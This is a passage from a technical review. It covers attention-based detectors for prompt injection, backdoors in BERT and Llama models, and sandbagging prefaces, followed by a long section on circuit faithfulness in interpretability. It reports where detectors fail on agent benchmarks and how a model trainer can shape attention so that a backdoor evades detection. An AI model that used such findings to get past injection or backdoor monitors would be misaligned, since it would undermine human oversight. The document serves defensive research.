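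The detector is built on the share of a head's attention that falls on the instruction. Hung and colleagues define this as the sum of the last token's attention weights on the instruction. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, point out that the published code uses a ratio instead:

focus = attention to instruction / (attention to instruction + attention to data)

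The ratio leaves out the start marker and other template tokens. If a head's attention sink grows, attention to the instruction and attention to the data shrink by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same.

To choose heads, Hung's team had GPT-4 write 30 harmless sentences and made an attack version of each by adding a simple injected instruction. They kept a head only if

mean(harmless) − 4 × sd(harmless) > mean(attack) + 4 × sd(attack)

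where sd is the standard deviation. Suppose a head's focus averages 0.80 on harmless prompts and 0.40 on attacks. If both standard deviations are 0.04, the head passes, because 0.64 is greater than 0.56. If both are 0.06, it fails, because 0.56 is less than 0.64. The rule therefore keeps heads that separate the two kinds of prompt very cleanly. It also keeps only heads whose focus on the instruction falls under attack, and this turned out to matter.

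The focus score of a prompt is the average focus of the chosen heads. Here is an invented example with two of them:

| Prompt | Head | Attention to instruction | Attention to data | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Harmless | B | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Injected | A | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Injected | B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The harmless prompt has a focus score of (0.75 + 0.90)/2 = 0.825, and the injected prompt has (0.30 + 0.50)/2 = 0.40. A detector that flags anything below 0.6 would classify both correctly.

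Hung and colleagues tested five open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on two public collections of injections. AUROC was 0.99 or 1.00 for every model on Open-Prompt-Injection, and 0.97 to 0.99 on a collection from the company deepset. Two commercial detectors that use only the text were less consistent. Protect AI's scored 0.69 on Open-Prompt-Injection and 0.90 on deepset, and Meta's Prompt-Guard scored 0.97 and 0.75.

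Very few heads produced these results. In Llama 3 8B, the rule kept about 0.3% of the heads, or roughly three of 1,024. Those heads gave an AUROC of 0.986 on the deepset data, while averaging all heads gave 0.821. A stricter rule that kept about one head gave 0.869.

The attack sentences used to choose heads were longer than the harmless ones because each had an added instruction, so length may have affected the result. To check this, the team gave Llama 3 the same instruction with data of different lengths. The focus score fell only slightly as the data got longer, so length probably explains little of the result on short prompts.

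### Attention Tracker on AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, using tools to do things such as read a bank statement or a colleague's messages. The AgentDojo benchmark simulates such tasks, with injections hidden in what the tools return. Kawasaki and Lee ran Attention Tracker on AgentDojo at the step where the agent reads the tool output containing the injection. They used the same five models, chose heads using the same synthetic sentences, and fixed a bug in the original code that could misplace the boundary between instruction and data.

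They also built a variant called AttnDA, which replaces the simple average with a linear classifier. Apart from a small correction for stability, each head's weight is

w = (mean(attack) − mean(harmless)) / (variance(attack) + variance(harmless))

and a prompt's score is the sum of w × focus over all heads. A head that separates the two kinds of prompt cleanly gets a large weight. Unlike Attention Tracker, AttnDA can use heads whose focus on the instruction rises under attack, which get a positive weight.

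The table shows AUROC averaged over the five models. InjecAgent tests agents that use tools, and LLMail-Inject contains attacks on a simulated email assistant.

| Test data | Attention Tracker, synthetic training | AttnDA, synthetic training | Attention Tracker, trained on same dataset | AttnDA, trained on same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
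| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

Attention Tracker did as well on deepset as in the original study, but on AgentDojo its average score was little better than guessing. Scores on AgentDojo varied by model, from 0.39 for the Qwen model to 0.83 for Gemma.

Kawasaki and Lee suspect that the length and structure of tool outputs cause the problem. Length could matter because attention disperses over more tokens. Suppose each of ten instruction tokens has an attention score 4 higher than every data token. With 100 data tokens, 85% of the head's attention goes to the instruction. With 2,000, only 21% does, even without an injection. A detection threshold set on short prompts would therefore flag long harmless ones.

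However, length alone doesn't explain an AUROC near 0.5, because injected prompts could still rank below harmless ones if long text lowered both groups' focus scores equally. In Llama 3, the two groups' scores largely overlapped, so the distraction effect itself must have been weak or irregular on this data.

#### Heads that shift the other way

The classifier's weights suggest why. In Qwen2 1.5B, nearly all heads that mattered on deepset and LLMail-Inject paid less attention to the instruction during an attack, as Attention Tracker assumes. On AgentDojo, 41.7% of heads paid more attention to it, and Attention Tracker's selection rule discards these heads.

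Kawasaki and Lee also compared the full lists of head weights learned from different datasets, using cosine similarity, where 0 means unrelated. The weights from AgentDojo had a similarity of only 0.06 to 0.17 with those from the other datasets, including the synthetic sentences. Because AgentDojo is small, part of this mismatch could be noise, so they refitted the classifier on random resamples of each dataset. The weights from pairs of AgentDojo resamples had an average similarity of 0.80, so sampling noise accounts for some of the mismatch but apparently not most of it.

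This fits the detection results. When Kawasaki and Lee trained AttnDA on AgentDojo, it scored 0.94 on held-out AgentDojo samples, but when they trained it on any of the other three benchmarks, it scored only 0.62 to 0.65. Attention does seem to differ between harmless and injected agent tasks, but AttnDA could learn little of that difference from the other benchmarks.

The weak point is the small dataset. Memory limits restricted Kawasaki and Lee to 51 AgentDojo samples from two simulated settings, a bank and a workplace chat, and they had to split these samples between training and testing. Resampling the test set gave a 95% interval of about 0.84 to 1.00 for AttnDA's result, but this interval leaves out the uncertainty from training on so few examples. About a quarter of the heads in the Qwen model did not reliably shift in the same direction across resamples, so the 41.7% is a rough figure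 and gives little information about any one head.

#### How much detail a detector should learn

A more detailed classifier is not necessarily better at detecting new attacks. Kawasaki and Lee trained a version for Qwen that also modelled how heads vary together. It scored 0.92 on AgentDojo but 0.41 on InjecAgent. The plain version, which treats heads as independent, scored 0.88 and 0.84. The relations between heads seem to be more specific to a dataset than the shifts in individual heads.

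Detectors based on attention still worked better on new datasets than one based on the residual stream. Kawasaki and Lee trained a classifier on the last layer's residual stream vectors, and it averaged 0.58 on datasets other than its own, compared with 0.75 for Attention Tracker and 0.79 for AttnDA. They suggest that these vectors hold more information about the particular words in a prompt, which makes overfitting easier.

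Other detectors also use learned weights instead of a fixed average. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) learns how much weight to give each head and each of the reply's first tokens. *AlignSentinel* (2026) trains a classifier on attention from all heads, and argues that Attention Tracker's threshold is hard to transfer to varied inputs, especially when the attacker writes the user's message.

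### Whether an injection is present or succeeds

Both studies above count any prompt containing an injection as an attack, even if the model ignores the injection. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, instead separated injections that the model followed from those it didn't. They tested five detection methods on two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, with 2,000 injected prompts per model and 1,000 harmless ones. They used language models to judge from each reply whether the attack had worked.

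The table compares Attention Tracker with PIShield, a classifier trained on the residual stream at the last token to distinguish clean prompts from injected ones. Each AUROC measures how well a method separates a group of attacks from the harmless prompts.

| Method | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
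| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker was much better than PIShield at detecting attacks that worked, but worse at detecting attacks that failed. Gupta and Tembey offer a plausible explanation. The model has to draw information from an injected instruction to follow it, and Attention Tracker measures something close to that. PIShield detects signs that an injection is present, which may be strongest when the attack is so blatant that the model detects it and refuses to follow it.

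A detector's overall result therefore depends on what share of the attacks in the test succeed. On Qwen, 40% did, and Attention Tracker's overall AUROC is the weighted average of its AUROC on successful attacks and on failed ones: 0.4 × 0.949 + 0.6 × 0.691 = 0.794. The same detector and model would score above 0.9 on a collection of mostly successful attacks and near 0.7 on a collection of mostly failed ones.

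The comparison is observational, so successful attacks may also differ from failed ones in wording or length. Gupta and Tembey made this more likely by replacing some failed attacks with strengthened versions that worked. These make up 234 of Gemma's 569 successful attacks (41%) but only 53 of Qwen's 800 (7%). The gap between successful and failed attacks is about equally large in both models, so the strengthened versions probably aren't its main cause.

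#### The fixed template

Attention Tracker scored 0.949 on successful attacks but 0.57 on AgentDojo. One reason may be that Gupta and Tembey put every prompt, including the harmless ones, into the same template, with a labelled task followed by labelled external content. This made the boundary between instruction and data explicit. An agent's tool outputs are often longer and less tidy, and Gupta and Tembey acknowledge that their format makes the boundary clearer than it may be in a natural agent task.

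Failed attacks could also have contributed to the weak result, if the smaller models in Kawasaki and Lee's test ignored most of the AgentDojo injections. But 0.57 is lower even than Attention Tracker's results on failed attacks in the fixed template, so failed attacks are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The models differed too, and no experiment has yet varied the template while keeping the model and the attacks the same.

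#### Separate signals for presence and success

A third study complicates the idea that Attention Tracker mainly measures an attack's influence. In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that Attention Tracker detected the presence of injections perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000 on each of six models. In a sentiment classification test, Qwen3 8B resisted all 500 injections with the two most strongly worded instructions, and Attention Tracker still flagged every one.

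The choice of attacks probably explains much of the difference. Qin's team mainly used a few standard types of injection, some similar to the simple one used to select Attention Tracker's heads, whereas Gupta and Tembey used a more varied collection. These heads may attend to an obvious override whether or not the model obeys it, but to a subtler one only when it works. If so, whether the focus score indicates that an injection is present or that it succeeded depends on the attack.

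Qin and colleagues dealt with this by training two linear classifiers on the focus ratios of all heads. The presence classifier separates clean prompts from injected ones. The breach classifier was trained only on injected prompts and predicts which ones the model will follow. Their system, BASIS, rejects a prompt only if both classifiers flag it. With the plainest instruction in the sentiment test, 322 of the 500 injections failed. Attention Tracker would have rejected all 322, while BASIS rejected 12.4% of them and let through 8 successful attacks (1.6% of the 500).

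In Qwen3 8B, the presence classifier used only about 10 heads per task, while the breach classifier typically used 100 to 300. The two classifiers' weights were almost unrelated, which Qin and colleagues take as evidence that detecting an injection and following it are distinct processes. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the training method favours short lists and drops heads that repeat information from other heads, so a head missing from a list may carry the same signal as one on it. Two lists of such different lengths would also overlap little by chance.

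#### Heads that read untrusted text

Experiments that change attention give better evidence of what these shifts do. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, gave each head a set of learned gates that weaken its attention to trusted text, such as the user's request, or to untrusted text, such as tool outputs. A gate with value g between 0 and 1 changes a head's attention score for a token to

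new score = score + log g

This multiplies the token's weight by g before softmax makes the weights sum to 1 again. The team trained only the gates, to make the model follow the user and ignore injections. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the strongest of several automated attackers succeeded 97% of the time without gates and 10% with them. Changing where heads attend is evidently enough to block many injections.

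Most gates made heads attend less to untrusted text, but a minority made them attend more. To find out what the minority did, Shilov's team switched on one group of gates at a time while the model summarised emails and could warn the user about injected instructions.

| Active gates | Injections the model flagged (%) | Injections the model followed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.03 | 0.86 |
| Only those turning heads away from untrusted text | 3.60 | 0.31 |
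| Only those turning heads towards untrusted text | 28.20 | 0.32 |
| All | 3.11 | 0.37 |

More attention to an attack can therefore help a model report it. The gates that turned heads away from injections made the model less likely to mention them, and their effect outweighed that of the other group when all gates were active. The model followed fewer than 1% of these injections even without gates, so this test provides little evidence about how the two groups affect obedience.

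These results are hard to reconcile with the focus score's assumption that attention to injected text is a bad sign in every important head. A detector that averages across heads could combine heads that help the model follow an injection with heads that help it detect one.

### Backdoored models

Defenders usually don't know a backdoor's trigger, but attention could help if triggers leave a recognisable mark.

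*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) reports that some heads in backdoored versions of BERT shift their attention to the trigger when it is present. In a model that classified film reviews, one head normally attended to words such as "brilliant" but attended to the trigger word "entirely" when it appeared. Heads that usually attended to the separator token or to neutral words shifted in the same way, and their attention became more concentrated. Removing heads that shifted made the model more accurate on texts with the trigger, so at least some of them help produce the planted behaviour.

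However, Lyu also showed that someone who controls a model's training can avoid this shift by shaping the model's attention directly. In models altered this way, attention was about as concentrated on average as in clean models, and heads gave similar amounts of attention to punctuation and special tokens. Other measures might still reveal a difference, but a defender cannot assume that a model with normal-looking attention is safe.

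#### Unusually similar heads

When the trigger is a whole sentence or a grammatical structure, attention has no single token to concentrate on. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, looked for a sign of backdoors that also covers these cases. They planted three kinds of backdoor in Llama 2 and measured how similarly pairs of heads attended from the reply to the prompt. The table gives the 99th percentile of cosine similarity, which only the most similar 1% of pairs exceed.

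| Trigger | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 0.915 | 0.992 |
| Grammatical structure | 0.885 | 0.972 |
| Several elements combined | 0.930 | 0.995 |

Jin and colleagues suggest that many heads attend to the trigger because it alone is enough to determine the output. The similarity figures don't establish this, since attention sinks can make heads look alike. If two heads each give 0.9 of their attention to the first token and the remaining 0.1 to different words, their cosine similarity is 0.81/0.82, or 0.988, even though the first token is the only one they both attend to. Similarity would also rise if a trigger made many heads dormant.

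The team also used the finding to repair models. They picked heads that were both unusually similar to others and influential on the output, trained them to attend more like the remaining heads, and then fine-tuned the model on clean text. In a BERT sentiment classifier with a grammatical trigger, the backdoor's success rate fell from 94% to 16%, with no loss of accuracy on clean text. A method that removes heads with concentrated attention left the success rate at 35%, probably because this kind of trigger doesn't concentrate attention.

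Fine-tuning without the realignment step left the success rate at 67%, so most of the reduction came from changing the attention patterns. To show that the selected heads were the right ones, the team would also need to realign the same number of randomly chosen heads.

### The topology of attention maps

Most detectors add up attention to particular parts of a prompt. Tsai, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Vulnerability*, instead examined the overall shape of attention patterns, using a branch of mathematics called topological data analysis. This doesn't require marking which tokens belong to the instruction and which to the data. The basic procedure has three steps:

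1. Average the attention patterns of all heads in a layer, and for each pair of tokens average the weights in the two directions.
2. Turn each averaged weight into a distance, 1 − weight, so that tokens with strong attention between them are close together.
3. Connect all pairs of tokens closer than some threshold, then raise the threshold gradually and record when loops appear and disappear.

Suppose four tokens form a square in which neighbours are 0.70 apart and opposite corners are 0.85 apart. A loop appears when the distance threshold for connecting tokens reaches 0.70. At 0.85 the opposite corners connect and fill in the loop, so its lifetime is 0.15. Long-lived loops indicate a clear structure at that scale, while short-lived ones may be noise.

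Tsai and colleagues compared ordinary reviews with the same reviews preceded by text meant to make a model perform badly on purpose (sandbagging). In BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DistilGPT2, the added text led to shorter-lived loops. The loops' values also clustered more tightly when programming requests contained an injected override, most clearly in CodeBERT, a model trained on code, but their lifetimes were not always shorter.

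This is far from a working detector. The largest models had about 125 million parameters, and the team used 20 to 50 examples per condition. They reported differences between groups but not accuracy on new prompts. Most of these models fill in or check words rather than carry out instructions, so the changes in attention reflect how the attacks were worded, not whether they succeeded.

The distances are also hard to interpret. Many loops in BERT appeared at a distance of about 0.01. Under the formula in step 2, every token in such a loop would have to exchange almost all its attention with each of two neighbours, which is impossible because weights sum to 1. A second description of the method includes rescaling the weights but not subtracting them from 1. If the weights themselves served as distances, tokens with little attention between them would count as close, and the loops would need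 a quite different interpretation.

Length may also account for some of the change, because the sandbagging preface made the hostile reviews longer than the ordinary ones. The harmless programming requests also began with a short preface. Adding a harmless preface of equal length to the ordinary reviews would show how much of the change comes from the hostile preface's content.

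## Whether a circuit found on one set of prompts holds on another

Wang and colleagues' 26-head circuit kept 87% of GPT-2 small's preference for the right name, but they measured this on the kinds of sentence they had used to find the circuit. Later researchers changed the sentences. Their results show that a circuit with a good average score may still fail on particular prompts or on slightly different ones, and that circuits with different parts may work the same way.

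### What faithfulness scores measure

To test a circuit alone, researchers ablate everything outside it and compare its output with the full model's. The simplest faithfulness score divides the circuit's average logit difference by the model's. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use a common refinement:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(model) − m(empty))

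Here m is the average logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one, and "empty" is a circuit with no working parts. If the model scores 4, the empty circuit −4 and the circuit 2, faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75. A score above 1 means the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the model does, which is also a mismatch because a circuit is supposed to reproduce the model's behaviour.

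Averaging over prompts can hide large errors. Suppose the model's logit difference is 3 on each of two prompts, while the circuit's is 7 on one and −1 on the other. The circuit's average is also 3, so its faithfulness is a perfect 1, even though it gets the second prompt wrong. Changing the ablation method can also change which circuit-finding method scores best, so *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, offers six kinds of test.

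### Extra repetition in the indirect-object task

According to Wang's team, their circuit drops the repeated name and outputs the other. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues wrote sentences on which this rule should fail. One version starts with John and Mary going to a store, then inserts "Mary was happy" before "John gave a drink to". Both names appear twice, so the rule leaves no name to output. Another version adds "Mary sat on a bench", so Mary appears three times. The table gives average logit differences on 200 prompts of each type.

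| Times "Mary" appears | Full model | Circuit alone | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original task) | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The model still preferred the right name, though less strongly. The circuit's performance barely dropped, and on both new versions of the prompts it did better than the model it was supposed to explain. Someone who checked only whether the circuit gave the right answer would have concluded that it generalised very well.

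When the circuit ran alone, most heads' attention to their usual target changed by less than 0.05 between the original and the new sentences. Only head 8.6 (head 6 in layer 8), one of the S-inhibition heads that steer the name movers away from "John", showed a substantial change in attention on both versions of the new sentences. In the full model, attention changed in more heads, particularly the name movers.

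Nainani's team traced the circuit's success to the ablation used to test it. In the original task only "John" is repeated, so the circuit includes the paths that carry information from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition. Running the circuit alone ablates the same paths from every other token. The isolated circuit therefore cannot detect that "Mary" is repeated and always suppresses "John", which leads it to the correct answer. Head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the isolated circuit.

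To see how the full model handles these sentences, the team restored the paths from the repeated "Mary" by adding edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. Adding 10 edges to the original 110 lowered faithfulness from 1.29 to 0.77 on the two-Mary version, and adding 20 lowered it from 2.59 to 0.78 on the three-Mary version. Path patching also identified the same name movers and S-inhibition heads as before. This is good evidence that GPT-2 reuses the same heads, although the extended circuits still fail to reproduce more than a fifth of the model's preference.

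Wang's rule, however, needs revising because the model can choose between two repeated names. Two S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John" even in the full model, which may explain why the model usually answers correctly. The team also suspects that head 2.2 plays a role. It is a previous-token head that responds more strongly to whichever name comes first, and both the model and the extended circuit did better when the name that came first was the right answer.

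### Inputs on which circuits do worst

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for a circuit's worst failures instead of its average performance. They measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's probabilities p for the next token and the circuit's probabilities q:

KL = Σ p(token) × log(p(token) / q(token))

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and a divergence of 0 means the two outputs are identical. If the model is certain of one token, the KL divergence depends only on the probability the circuit gives that token. A divergence of 0.6 then corresponds to a probability of about 55%, 5 to about 0.7%, and 14.6 to about one in two million.

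The researchers tested Wang's circuit and two others. The docstring circuit names the next undescribed parameter in a Python function's documentation, and the greater-than circuit completes sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. They ablated the rest of the model by substituting its outputs on a replacement prompt. They paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 replacements, giving a million pairs per task. In a second test, they used only replacements that closely matched the original prompt. For the indirect-object task, these differed from the original only in the names.

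| Circuit | Mean KL, any replacement | Highest KL, any replacement | Mean KL, matched replacement | Highest KL, matched replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The worst indirect-object prompt looks ordinary: "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The model's top answer was "Tiffany" and the circuit's was "them". In the replacement prompt, Samuel and Adam have gone to the garden and Daniel then gives a drink to someone, so "them" would be a natural ending. The circuit's answer probably came from the replaced components, which would mean that they strongly influence the output.

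Mixing prompts freely is a harsher test than the one the circuit's discoverers used, but uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend it by arguing that the place and object should not matter under Wang's explanation. Matched replacements lowered the average sharply, but the worst case was still more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. In one such prompt, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house, and Jacob then gives someone a necklace. The model's answer was "Stephen" and the circuit's was "Jacob".

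The researchers noticed that the indirect-object circuit did especially badly when the gift was a kiss or a necklace. They speculate that some heads outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Breaking the results down by object supported the pattern, but other explanations are possible. In the ten worst pairs with free mixing, a basketball appears as often as a kiss. In all ten, a man gives something to a woman while the replacement mentions only men, so gender may also matter. With matched replacements, all ten of the worst prompts contain the phrase "had a lot of fun".

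The greater-than circuit did much better, giving the same top answer as the model even in its ten worst cases. Seven of the docstring circuit's ten worst pairs used the same replacement function, which had a parameter called "file", and the circuit predicted "file" each time.

Comparing outputs prompt by prompt catches failures that an average hides. The researchers proved that 1,736 independent samples are enough to give the sample's 99.5th percentile a 99% chance of being at least as high as the true 99th percentile. This guarantee covers only prompts drawn from the same templates, and the indirect-object set contained only eight possible gifts. It also excludes the worst 1% of prompts, which would interest an attacker most.

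### Families of prompts

A circuit found by averaging over thousands of prompts may combine several ways of doing the task. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) therefore traces a separate circuit for each prompt that a model answered correctly. Its 3,000 indirect-object prompts cover two name orders and 15 wordings.

The method starts with components that directly favour the right name, and it needs no replacement prompts. For each head among them, it finds the signals that earlier components wrote into the residual stream and that the head's QK circuit responds to. It then calculates which of these signals would have to be removed for the head's attention weight to fall below a threshold, and repeats the process for earlier heads.

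In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear families according to whether the correct name came first or second. In Pythia-160M they grouped by wording instead, and in Gemma 2 2B they did not divide sharply. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already reported subtle differences between the two name orders in GPT-2 small.

In GPT-2, the two prompt families share many heads, but these heads can receive different signals. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and name mover 9.9 uses that mark to find the name. When the right name comes first, the mark doesn't help, and head 9.9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure. A list of heads would not show this difference. The descriptions of these signals are tentative, because a language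 model wrote them after reading texts in which each signal was strong. In an automated test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a meaningful description, compared with 31% in Gemma.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) also found that different templates produce different circuits. It argues that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited. But a circuit found on one template may still work on another, even if different edges matter for each. A transfer test checks this directly by running a circuit found on one set of prompts on a different set.

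### Moving circuits between versions of a task

Rai and colleagues ran transfer tests on 32 variants of four tasks in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The variants differed in features such as the number of people in a sentence or whether the sentence was active or passive. Each circuit contained the 5% of edges that mattered most. A circuit passed if it was about as faithful on another variant as that variant's own circuit, allowing for noise.

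| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling what a box contains | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Most pairs transferred in only one direction. This can happen when a harder variant requires everything an easier one does and more. In one Llama example, a circuit based mainly on sums of three numbers also worked for sums of two, but a circuit based on sums of two did not work for sums of three. The losses could be large. In Qwen, the faithfulness of a circuit found on questions about the first item in a list of boxes fell from 0.93 on those questions to 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

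A circuit may fail to transfer even when the model uses the same mechanism, because the 5% limit may exclude edges that matter slightly more on the new variant. The allowance for noise also came only from resampling the test prompts, so it doesn't account for variation between repeated searches for circuits. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the strongest evidence that a model can do one task in more than one way.

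Some circuits transfer widely. Yao and colleagues replaced the outputs of their subject-verb agreement circuit with its outputs on sentences whose subject had the opposite number. This moved the model's preference 82% of the way to the other verb form for 13 subjects not used to find the circuit, and 85% of the way for 36 new verb pairs. Patching between sentence templates worked about as well as patching within one, except that outputs from the "SIMPLE" template did not work in the others.

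A circuit can also have high faithfulness while combining two separate mechanisms. Rai's team searched for a single circuit in Llama on an equal mixture of addition and box questions. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as good as circuits found on each task alone (0.92 and 0.60). Yet the addition circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. Testing the mixed circuit on each task would not have revealed the two mechanisms, so the team had to find a separate circuit for each task and test it on the other.

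### Different circuits with the same function

Circuits can also differ for reasons unrelated to how the model works. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task and prompt structure fixed and changed only how common the tokens were. Each prompt contained five random tokens, a target, ten more random tokens, and then the first five again. The model had to repeat the target, a task induction heads typically perform.

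The team sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and matched the bands for word length. A fifth condition, the control, sampled words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. With three random draws of prompts per condition and five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, this gave 75 circuits.

An algorithm called ACDC found the circuits. It starts with every edge in the model and replaces each edge's value with the one it has on a corrupted prompt, here one without the repetition. If the output barely changes, ACDC removes the edge permanently. When two edges can do the same job, removing one makes the other essential, so small differences between prompts can determine which one remains.

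The overlap figures below are Jaccard similarities, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number found in either.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band (%) | Accuracy on other bands (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42 | 39 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92 | 90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96 | 95 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93 | 90 |
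| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88 | 86 |

Circuits work nearly as well on other bands as on their own, even though their edges differ. In the 1.4B model, circuits from different bands share only 37% of their combined edges. In every model, overlap is reliably higher within a band, which suggests some specialisation. But two circuits from the same band differ almost as much as two from different bands, so most of the variation comes from repeating the search with new prompts.

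These averages combine uneven results. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored only 72% on rare words. Bayat Makou's team attributes this gap to circuit size, since the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the common-word circuits.

#### The shared core

The strict core, made up of edges that appeared in all five conditions, kept 71% of the full circuits' accuracy on its own in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Adding edges found in three or four of the conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70M parameters. Edges unique to one condition produced no accuracy on their own, and about 90% of them appeared in only one of the three draws.

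The team also added the rest of a band's edges to the strict core and compared the gains in accuracy across bands. Gains on other bands were 81% to 97% as large as on the band the edges came from. The paper describes the added edges as unique to one band, but the gains match the whole gap between the strict core and the full circuits in all five models, so the test apparently included edges that several bands share. That would make the broad transfer less surprising, though it still supports the claim that the circuits are largely interchangeable.

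Circuits still had a small advantage on their own band, between 1.6 and 2.9 percentage points. It disappeared with zero ablation, but that method left the three largest models close to chance, where differences are hard to detect. With mean ablation, the advantage was not statistically significant in any model, though in the 1.4B model the gain on other bands was only 66% of the gain on the same band. The results therefore provide no reliable evidence of specialisation, but they do not rule it out.

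The team ran two more checks for differences that average accuracy might hide. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits were either both right or both wrong on a given prompt in 78% to 93% of cases, and this was slightly more common for pairs from different bands than for pairs from the same band. The team also swapped residual stream vectors between prompts from different bands. At the best layer, the model then gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, as often as when both prompts came from the same band. The swaps are weaker evidence about the mechanism because the best layer was at or near the end of each model, where the vector may already contain the answer.

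#### How loose evaluation inflates accuracy

A circuit's accuracy depends heavily on which connections the test leaves active. Suppose a head sends its output to three later heads, and the circuit includes only one of these connections. Edge-level evaluation keeps that connection and ablates the other two. Source-level evaluation keeps all three, because the sending head belongs to the circuit.

Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the strict core both ways. Accuracy was higher under source-level evaluation, by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest, where it rose from about 12% to about 97%. A very incomplete circuit can therefore look almost perfect. Many earlier studies used source-level or similar evaluation, so their faithfulness scores are better read as upper limits for the edges they identified.

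#### A positive control

A finding of no difference in function means little unless the tests can detect one, so the team trained ten small transformers on a task in which the first token determined the rule. With one cue, the model had to copy the answer from the prompt. With the other, it had to ignore everything between the cue and the final query token and look up the answer in a memorised table.

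Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablation confirmed that, after the first layer, copying depended on attention heads and the memorised rule depended on MLPs. Circuits from repeated searches on the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21 and were 58% accurate on the other rule, where guessing between the two rules' answers would give 50%. The transfer test can therefore distinguish two clearly separate mechanisms, but the control does not show that it would detect subtler differences in a large pretrained model.

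#### How far the result extends

The team repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement, using sentences with a distracting noun between subject and verb. Across the bands matched for word length, a circuit's gains on other bands were 94% to 99% as large as on its own. Only Pythia-410M showed a statistically reliable own-band advantage, which was 1.9 percentage points. Rare-word circuits were not consistently larger on this task, so the size difference seems specific to copying.

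Both tasks used models from one family with at most 1.4 billion parameters. The conditions were designed to differ only in word frequency, but frequency can vary with meaning and with which words tend to occur together. The team had only three draws per condition and recommends at least five for the larger models. ACDC keeps or removes an edge at all token positions at once, so the experiment could miss differences between frequency bands that use the same edge at different positions.

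The result probably does not extend to every change of prompt. Copying requires the same operation whether a word is common or rare. All nine of Rai's pairs for continuing a repeated sequence transferred in both directions, but most of the indirect-object and box pairs did not. Bayat Makou's team also did not examine differences in what an edge carries, such as the signals that head 9.9 receives for the two name orders. Two circuits could therefore have identical edges and still identify the right name in different ways.

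## Why a single head rarely has a single function

Researchers usually name a head after the task they were studying when they found it. Kamath and colleagues label heads this way in their diagrams, but don't expect a head to play only that role on broader text. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral 7B into twelve operations, such as attending to the previous token or to an earlier copy of the current one. In the median head, the most common operation accounted for only 23% of the attention outside the sinks.

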